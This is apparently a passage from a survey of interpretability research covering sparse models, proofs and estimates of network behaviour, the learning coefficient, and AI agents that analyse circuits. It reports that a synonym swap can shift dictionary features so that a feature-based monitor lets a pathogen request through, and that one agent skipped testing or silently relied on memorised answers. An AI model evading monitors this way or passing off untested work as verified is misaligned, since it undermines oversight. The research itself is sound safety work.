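Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights constant gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places for the connections to go. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses thousands of times that many weights for each token.

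A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so the chip must either run them through its fast circuits along with all the zeros or use its slow circuits. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

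Developers are unlikely to accept that cost for a commercial model, and Gao and colleagues agree that sparse models will probably never reach the frontier. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

They reply that sparse models can be useful without being products. They propose training a series of them, up to GPT-3's ability, and cataloguing the circuits that recur. Researchers would then know what to look for in frontier models, as they did with induction heads. Training the series would still be expensive, and GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the catalogue might contain little about the long-term planning or deception that worries safety teams most.

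### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the compute required: finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second with *bridges*.

They train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one that has the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP block, a bridge translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder $f_i$ turns dense activations $h_i^d$ into sparse ones, and its decoder $g_i$ turns sparse activations $h_i^s$ back into dense ones. Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and the bridges have to meet three further demands:

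- Translated activations should be close to the other model's real ones.
- If the dense model runs up to block $i$ and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's output $y^d$.
- The output should also match if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

With $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ for the rest of the sparse and dense models from block $i$ on, the last two demands add these terms to the loss:

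$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^d))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

where KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ.

Researchers can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and added the translated change from "double" to "single". The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

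These results show that the bridge found directions that affect the dense model's output in the expected way, but the dense model may still compute the type of quotation mark with a different circuit. Two programs can store the same variable but calculate it differently, as the disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza showed.

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model have trouble with largely the same tokens, and that they agree about as closely as dense models trained from different random starting points. The long-list trick also suggests that dense models average over brackets in a similar way, although a model using another method could fail on long lists too.

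Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give a reason to doubt that a sparse model can faithfully stand in for a dense one. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs. The circuits in the dense version and in one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The two versions seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. Researchers therefore can't assume that dense and sparse models have matching circuits, and whether they find a match depends on how they compare the circuits. The results don't settle whether a bridged model would be a faithful stand-in, because no bridges linked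 these models and different connections can implement the same algorithm.

Bridges don't remove the cost problem either. A sparse model that matched a frontier model on all text would have to be about as capable, and nobody can afford to train one. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. A safety team could use it to study what causes a model to refuse a request, but would learn little about behaviour outside that range. None of the 2026 studies described here tested bridges on a larger model. Drori trained some bridges but did not use them in his results.

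### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other designs limit how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. An early one, SoLU, made neurons compete so that a few would dominate. Barez and colleagues explain that SoLU made more neurons interpretable, but that the weaker neurons still carried mixtures of features, which a later normalisation step could amplify again.

A hard limit on how many neurons can be active closes that loophole. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only the eight most active could affect the output at any token. In a detection test like Goodfire's, descriptions of its neurons gave 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the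 dense one. That is a much smaller overhead than OpenAI's, but nobody knows whether it would stay that small in a large model.

The model is also useful for testing other methods, because researchers know which neurons produced each layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and found that the transcoder's output directions matched those of the real neurons much better than the SAE's did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47.

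The approach that has come closest to practical models changes only the attention heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every connection between two positions in the text in existing models. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 4% on a typical prediction.

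The circuits for several tasks in OLMo-7B and the much smaller GPT-2 then needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections between components. For instance, GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads instead of 61 to copy a sequence of letters. Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. When GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. However, the MLP layers are as dense as before, and OLMo-7B was trained this way only on passages of 512 tokens, far shorter than the texts that AI agents work with.

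This largely answers the objection about cost, at least for attention. The simpler circuits may still differ from the original model's, since the extra training lets the model reorganise how it moves information. That would matter to someone who wanted to explain the original, but a developer could release the sparse version instead, and the circuits would then be those of the model people use.

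## Proofs, estimates and learning theory

Tests on a sample of inputs can miss rare behaviour such as a backdoor. Three research programmes look for more general statements: proofs of how well a network performs, estimates of its behaviour calculated from its weights, and a mathematical theory of how its solution changes during training.

### From explanation to proof

If a network has few enough possible inputs, anyone can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes no understanding of how the network works, and the computation required grows exponentially with input length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation of the network could replace most of that computation.

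Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they got 99.92% of sequences right. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number 10 below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention as the largest does.

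Each proof has two parts. The first is a short mathematical argument that some calculation $C$ on the weights $\theta$ never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture:

$$C(\theta) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

The second part is the record of running that calculation on one network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

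Explanations shorten the calculation by showing which cases cover others. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, and if the right answer scores highest on several inputs, it also scores highest on any mixture of them. The network must therefore get 50, 12, 30, 7 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, as in 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. The order of the numbers has little effect on the network's output, so the calculation can assume the worst order. That leaves combinations of three numbers to check instead of four.

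An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention rises steeply with the size of a number. Numbers far below the largest receive so little attention that it barely matters which ones they are. The proof can therefore treat them as a group, assume the worst member of that group, and check only pairs of numbers.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
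| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the share that the proof can guarantee falls. The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of four million but lowers the guaranteed share by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed share by 25 points.

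Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally relied on more of the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The guarantee can therefore serve as a score for explanations. Because it covers every input, a researcher can't inflate it by choosing convenient test prompts.

### Small errors that add up

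The parts of this network that a simplification leaves out look like noise and mostly cancel when the network runs. Unless someone shows why they cancel, a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way.

An invented example shows how much taking the worst case of each term separately can weaken a guarantee. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on $y$, which is 0 or 1. The first term is $-10y$ and the second is $10y$ plus or minus 0.1, so the sum never falls below −0.1. Taking the worst cases separately means using $y=1$ in the first term and $y=0$ in the second, which gives −10.1. If we know that the second term mostly follows $y$, we can move that part into the first term, where it cancels, and recover −0.1. Gross and colleagues used this trick in the shortest proof in the table. Without it, the guarantee would have been 34.9% instead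 of 70.2%, for about the same amount of work.

The trick works only where researchers know how the terms are related. Gross and colleagues could replace the head's combined attention weights with a very simple approximation with little loss. But those weights are the product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network.

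### Neurons as rectangles

The networks in that study had no MLP layers, which are usually the hardest part to simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP layer of a network that uses the Pizza algorithm for addition modulo 59. Earlier work had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed the computation between them by testing every pair of numbers.

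As in the network of He and colleagues, each neuron reads a wave with some phase $\phi$ and writes one with phase $2\phi$, with the phases spread roughly evenly. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up such neurons amounts to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and with infinitely many neurons the sum would become

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

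The right-hand side is the score that peaks at the correct answer. A real network has a few hundred neurons, so its rectangles only approximate the area.

Yip and colleagues use school calculus to bound the error. They set aside a linear part of the layer, which leaves a curve whose slope never exceeds 2. Within each rectangle, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the total holds for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

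This proves an upper bound on the error for each of the network's four frequencies. The bounds range from 48% to 70% of the typical size of the true area, and any bound below 100% carries some information. The actual error, found by trying every input, was only 3% to 5%. The bounds are much larger because rectangles that are too tall often sit next to ones that are too short, and Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to account for how these errors cancel.

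The close analysis also solved a puzzle about the Pizza. The method fails when $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other on the circle, yet this network's scores looked more like the Clock's. The Clock formula explained 98% of their variance and the Pizza formula 86%. Most neurons turned out to carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which contributes a multiple of

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

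For opposite numbers, $w_k(a-b)$ is half a turn, so the first factor, including its minus sign, equals 1. The second wave therefore supports the right answer most strongly where the main wave vanishes.

### Proofs for larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one kind of network at a time. That labour matters less now that AI systems can write long formal proofs for a computer to check. However, the calculation on the weights still has to run, and a machine-written proof reduces the compute needed only if it groups the cases better. Finding a better grouping requires an explanation of the network.

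*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to get proofs from crosscoders, the shared dictionaries that reconstruct several layers at once. Researchers would need to work out the procedure only once and could then apply it to any model with a crosscoder. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the largest possible gap between the real activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's version. In outline,

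$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + r_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $r_\ell$ is the new error that arises there. Errors can grow very fast under this rule. If every layer could double the old error and add 0.01, the limit would be about 10 after ten layers and about $10^{26}$ after the 93 layers of Kimi K3.

Much of the new error comes from neurons that mix several features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising such mixing during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

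Other researchers seek guarantees only for a small neighbourhood of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines whether the features that SAEs and transcoders report stay the same when the wording changes. In its example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", but after a synonym swap the strongest features concern workplace culture. A monitor that relies on these features would let the reworded request through.

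They compared the 20 strongest features before and after such changes. When they swapped one word for a synonym, roughly 11 of the 20 stayed the same in GPT-2's SAE and about 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B's. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of these swaps.

Ladner and Althoff then used neural network verification software to bound the gap between GPT-2 and its dictionaries. For each token, they drew a region around the embeddings of its synonyms, then looked for the largest possible mismatch over the corresponding activations. The gap grew in later layers, where they considered the dictionaries arguably too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully. Training an SAE with this verification in mind lowered the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature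 would survive every allowed change.

The software could handle only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, because carrying the whole region through the full model was too hard. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, but its experiments are on image models.

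Proofs about a frontier system would need a way to keep errors from multiplying across around a hundred layers. They would also have to be much tighter than those for the toy models, because a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy leaves almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unaccounted for, and a single sequence is enough to trigger a backdoor. Researchers would still need a precise definition of deception before they could prove anything about it.

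### Estimates that aim to beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, now pursues the less demanding goal of producing estimates instead of proofs. A proof has to allow for unexplained errors adding up in the worst possible way, while an estimate can treat them as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Such estimates may be wrong, but so may conclusions drawn from a sample of test prompts.

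ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an automated detector classifies an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone can tell from the structure of the system that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

About three million runs would be enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs.

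The estimate depends on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A useful method would have to find that trigger in the weights.

ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation of a network's structure, it is always possible to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. Running a network on $N$ random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of

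$$\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

ARC wants a method that works from the network's structure and is at least as accurate as those $N$ runs in about the same time. ARC expects it to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them so much structure.

ARC is strict about reasoning from structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested, but there is otherwise reason to expect an average of 0. A pollster would estimate an average close to 1. ARC's method would count only those hundred inputs and assume nothing about the rest without a structural reason. A model that behaves well only during tests would fool the pollster, though ARC's approach seems perverse for ordinary questions.

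The explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, since an algorithm would use it, not a person. This would answer the objection that no short summary can capture a large model, but people would get only a number, without learning why the model behaves as it does.

### A network with 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand language models completely. ARC had put most of its effort into a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

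The version for two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC considers it fully understood. Its choice depends on the sign of

$$a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the inputs are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match this.

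ARC also counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation has to take as given adds one bit to the total. For this network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the nearly equal coefficients. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and it seems plausible that this network meets that condition.

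The next network handles three numbers with 32 parameters, and ARC more or less understands it. The one after that handles ten numbers with 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and several track the largest number when one item is left out. These values are useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest of the rest is the second largest overall. ARC also built a network by hand on this principle, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy.

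Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the handmade design. It therefore could not calculate the 95.3% from the weights as efficiently as by sampling, and said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. Running the network already gives that figure, but a method for calculating it from the weights might also reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample.

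The modular addition network has hundreds of times as many weights as the 432-parameter network, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. A few waves describe most of the larger network, but ARC could find no comparably tidy structure in the smaller one. ARC's standard is also stricter than usual, because a researcher must turn the explanation into a competitive estimate and account for the approximation errors.

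### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took networks with random weights and estimated their average output over random inputs.

For example, if a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron sets negative values to zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Getting within 0.01 of that by sampling would typically take about 3,400 runs.

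Wu and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation layer by layer. They describe the activations by their averages, by how pairs of neurons vary together, and by higher-order statistics called *cumulants*, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's statistics from the previous layer's statistics and the weights. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

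For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In theory, this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width at fixed depth. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the programs often run slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

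The results for rare events matter more for safety. Sampling with $N$ runs is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in $N$. With similar compute, the new method sometimes estimated this probability to within 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1 in $N$.

Random networks are the easy case because their activations stay close to a bell curve, so the simplest statistics contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order combinations important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC wants to supply the method with "advice" about which combinations matter, updated after every training step. It hopes to get this advice by monitoring training and detecting structure as it enters the model. Its published results on trained networks are still partial. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with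 one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC has also launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Applying this method to a frontier system would take several more steps. It would have to handle attention, hundreds of billions of active weights, and repeated passes through the same weights, which is how a language model generates text. ARC expects even random networks that reuse their weights to be much harder than the ones it has solved. The method would also need a mathematical description of the inputs the system will receive, and a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs even from a model smarter than the detector.

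If all this worked, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, including from situations that never came up in training. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. He also sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. Feedback that quick is unusual for such theoretical research, which makes ARC's results on trained networks worth following.

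### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with how the complexity of a solution affects learning. It looks for laws that would apply to networks in general, whereas He et al. derived equations for how one small network learns modular addition. The theory underlies much of *developmental interpretability*, the study of how mechanisms form during training, which Barez et al. list as one of six main orientations in the field.

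Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights to get a given solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

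where $c$ is a constant. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$. The loss stays below 0.01 while $w$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and below 0.0001 while it is between −0.01 and 0.01. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the range by a factor of 10, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, the range shrinks only by a factor of 3.2 and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

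If every direction were like the first example, $\lambda$ would be half the number of weights. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change with little or no effect, so $\lambda$ is usually much lower. That makes it a better measure of a solution's complexity than its parameter count.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take a random walk that favours low loss and stays close to the start. They then compute

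$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\overline{L(w)}-L(w^*)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\overline{L(w)}$ is the average loss during the walk. If the loss rises steeply when the weights wander, the solution needs precise weights and the estimate is high.

The theory predicts when a learner should exchange one solution for another. For a learner that weighs up all possible weights in the light of $n$ examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

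$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 20$, and a better one has a loss of 0.05 and $\lambda = 60$. With 1,000 examples, the better solution's first term is 50 lower but its second is 276 higher, so the formula favours the crude one. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 500 lower and the second 368 higher, so the formula favours the better one. This could explain why networks learn in stages. But the formula describes an idealised learner, and ordinary training follows slopes in the loss, so it may take a different path.

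The coefficient can reveal a change in the network that does not appear in the loss. In the modular addition network, for example, it should fall when weight decay removes the memorised answers, because the trigonometric circuit needs less information in the weights. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow one another, then common longer phrases, and later formed the two kinds of attention head that make up the induction circuit.

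Researchers can estimate the coefficient for much larger networks, since the random walk needs little more than ordinary training steps. Lau and colleagues introduced the estimator in 2023 and tested it on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory. By 2025, other researchers had applied it to Pythia language models with more than a billion parameters. Estimates for real language models can't be checked this way because the correct value is unknown. They also depend on settings such as the walk's step size and how strongly it is pulled back toward its starting point.

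Scale is therefore a smaller obstacle here than for proofs. But the coefficient is a single number, so when it changes, researchers need other methods to find out what the model has learned. They can narrow the search by restricting the measurement to one attention head or one kind of text. The coefficient also depends on the data used to measure the loss, and a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that data could leave it almost unchanged. To use the coefficient to warn a developer about a frontier model, researchers would have to link particular changes in it to particular mechanisms, and show that the link holds for mechanisms they had not found by other means.

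## Having AI systems do the analysis

Most of the methods described so far depend on people to run experiments and interpret the results, and few people can do this work. If a researcher took ten minutes to label one neuron, labelling the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 38 years of full-time work. Thousands of copies of an AI agent could divide the job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running an agent at roughly 4 dollars an hour, compared with the 150 dollars an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, and at the same speed, agents could label every neuron for about 300,000 dollars instead of 11 million.

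Examining everything would be too expensive even with cheap agents. Those neurons have about 102 billion possible direct connections, and checking each one for one cent would cost about a billion dollars. Like a human researcher, agents would also have to find the circuit that matters, label its parts, hypothesize how they work, test the hypothesis, and combine the results into one account.

### Finding the circuit

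Researchers first automated the search for circuits. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which treats a model as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. It patches one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 such connections, and ACDC starts the search from scratch for every behaviour.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a network to do the searching. It starts with the 3,000 connections that a quick estimate ranks as most important. At each step it can cut up to 30 connections, cut everything that leaves one component, or stop. After each cut, a program runs GPT-2 small once and scores the remaining circuit's faithfulness as

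$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the same measure with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1. The reward for each cut is the resulting increase in

$$w\left(1-\frac{k}{3000}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\ \tau-f)$$

where $k$ is the number of connections left, $\tau$ is a target for faithfulness, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness drops below the target.

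After training on 12 behaviours, the network searched for circuits behind seven new ones, such as completing "The capital of France is". Researchers had already identified 44 important components by hand for six of the seven, and the network's circuits contained 42 of them, so what it had learned about pruning also applied to behaviours it wasn't trained on.

It has not reduced the total computing needed, though. A search with the network took about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 small, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training the network took around 600,000. The network would have to handle about 100 behaviours to make up for that training. ACDC also found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison. Extra training on a new behaviour improved the network's circuits but took about 40,000 runs each time, more than ACDC would have needed.

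Khadka had to leave out induction, the mechanism that transferred best from toy models. In GPT-2 small, a faithful induction circuit appeared only among about 16,000 candidate connections, too many for the network to handle. A person still has to choose each behaviour, write the prompts and work out what the circuit does.

### Explaining the parts

Automatic labelling and automatic circuit search began at about the same time. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to describe the text that activates a neuron. By 2026, the agents in Goodfire's neuron study ran their own experiments before writing a description. An explanation of a circuit also has to state what each part contributes to the task.

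*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do that, using 84 small transformers for which the correct explanation was known. Each began as a short program that software compiled into weights. Further training made the weights look more like an ordinary network's while preserving the program's structure. The agents received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task.

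One network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its first MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the signal. An agent noticed that the MLP layer's output had a different size at "x" than at other tokens, and guessed that the layer was an "x" detector. The agent then planned to swap activations between "x" and other tokens. If the guess was right, the network's outputs should change as though the tokens had been swapped.

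The system, called HYVE, makes an agent follow these steps for each component: observe, propose a hypothesis, test it, and try again if the test refutes it, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component roles right | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Tasks right | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
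| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The scores in the first row overstate the agents' ability. The agents chose each role from five categories, and 72 of the 163 components belonged to a single category, so an agent that always picked that category would have scored 44%. Written descriptions are closer to what a researcher needs, and none of the models scored above 0.59 on those. The circuits are also tiny, averaging fewer than two components each.

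### Where agents go wrong

The agents rarely had trouble proposing a hypothesis, but did less well at testing it. On a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three commercial models averaged 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

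Agents may also skip the tests unless they are required to run them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model as HYVE but without HYVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks as HYVE did. Identifying the right task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood the mechanism or examined the network.

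Khan and colleagues then tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Other researchers had already found the circuit, which has ten components. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the small networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose an agent by its score on toy circuits.

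Joining the parts into one account has been tested the least. HYVE summarises one circuit at a time, and a person supplies each one. It doesn't combine the circuits for different abilities, which an account of a whole model would require.

### Agents that already know the answer

Many tests of interpretability agents involve reproducing published findings, which language models may have read during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave circuits from six published analyses to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with those of the experts. But so did the explanations of a simpler system, in which the same model read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own.

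Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the best-known of these circuits, which names the recipient in a short story. Claude listed specific attention heads and their functions without running anything. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

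To see how much the agent relied on the evidence, they scrambled its experimental results by degrees:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so it was using the evidence. If it had been reciting from memory, even fully shuffled results would have made little difference. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

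The published answers aren't always reliable either, so an agent that disagrees with them may be right. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

They therefore proposed a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

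$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{where}}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{what}}}\right)$$

where JSD measures the change in the model's predicted probabilities. The first term comes from swapping the weights that decide where the heads attend, and the second from swapping those that decide what they copy. Heads that an agent puts in the same group should be close together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The agent did worst on the largest circuit, which has 64 heads. This test can expose a bad grouping, but it can't detect a good grouping with the wrong description.

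### Do internal tools help an agent?

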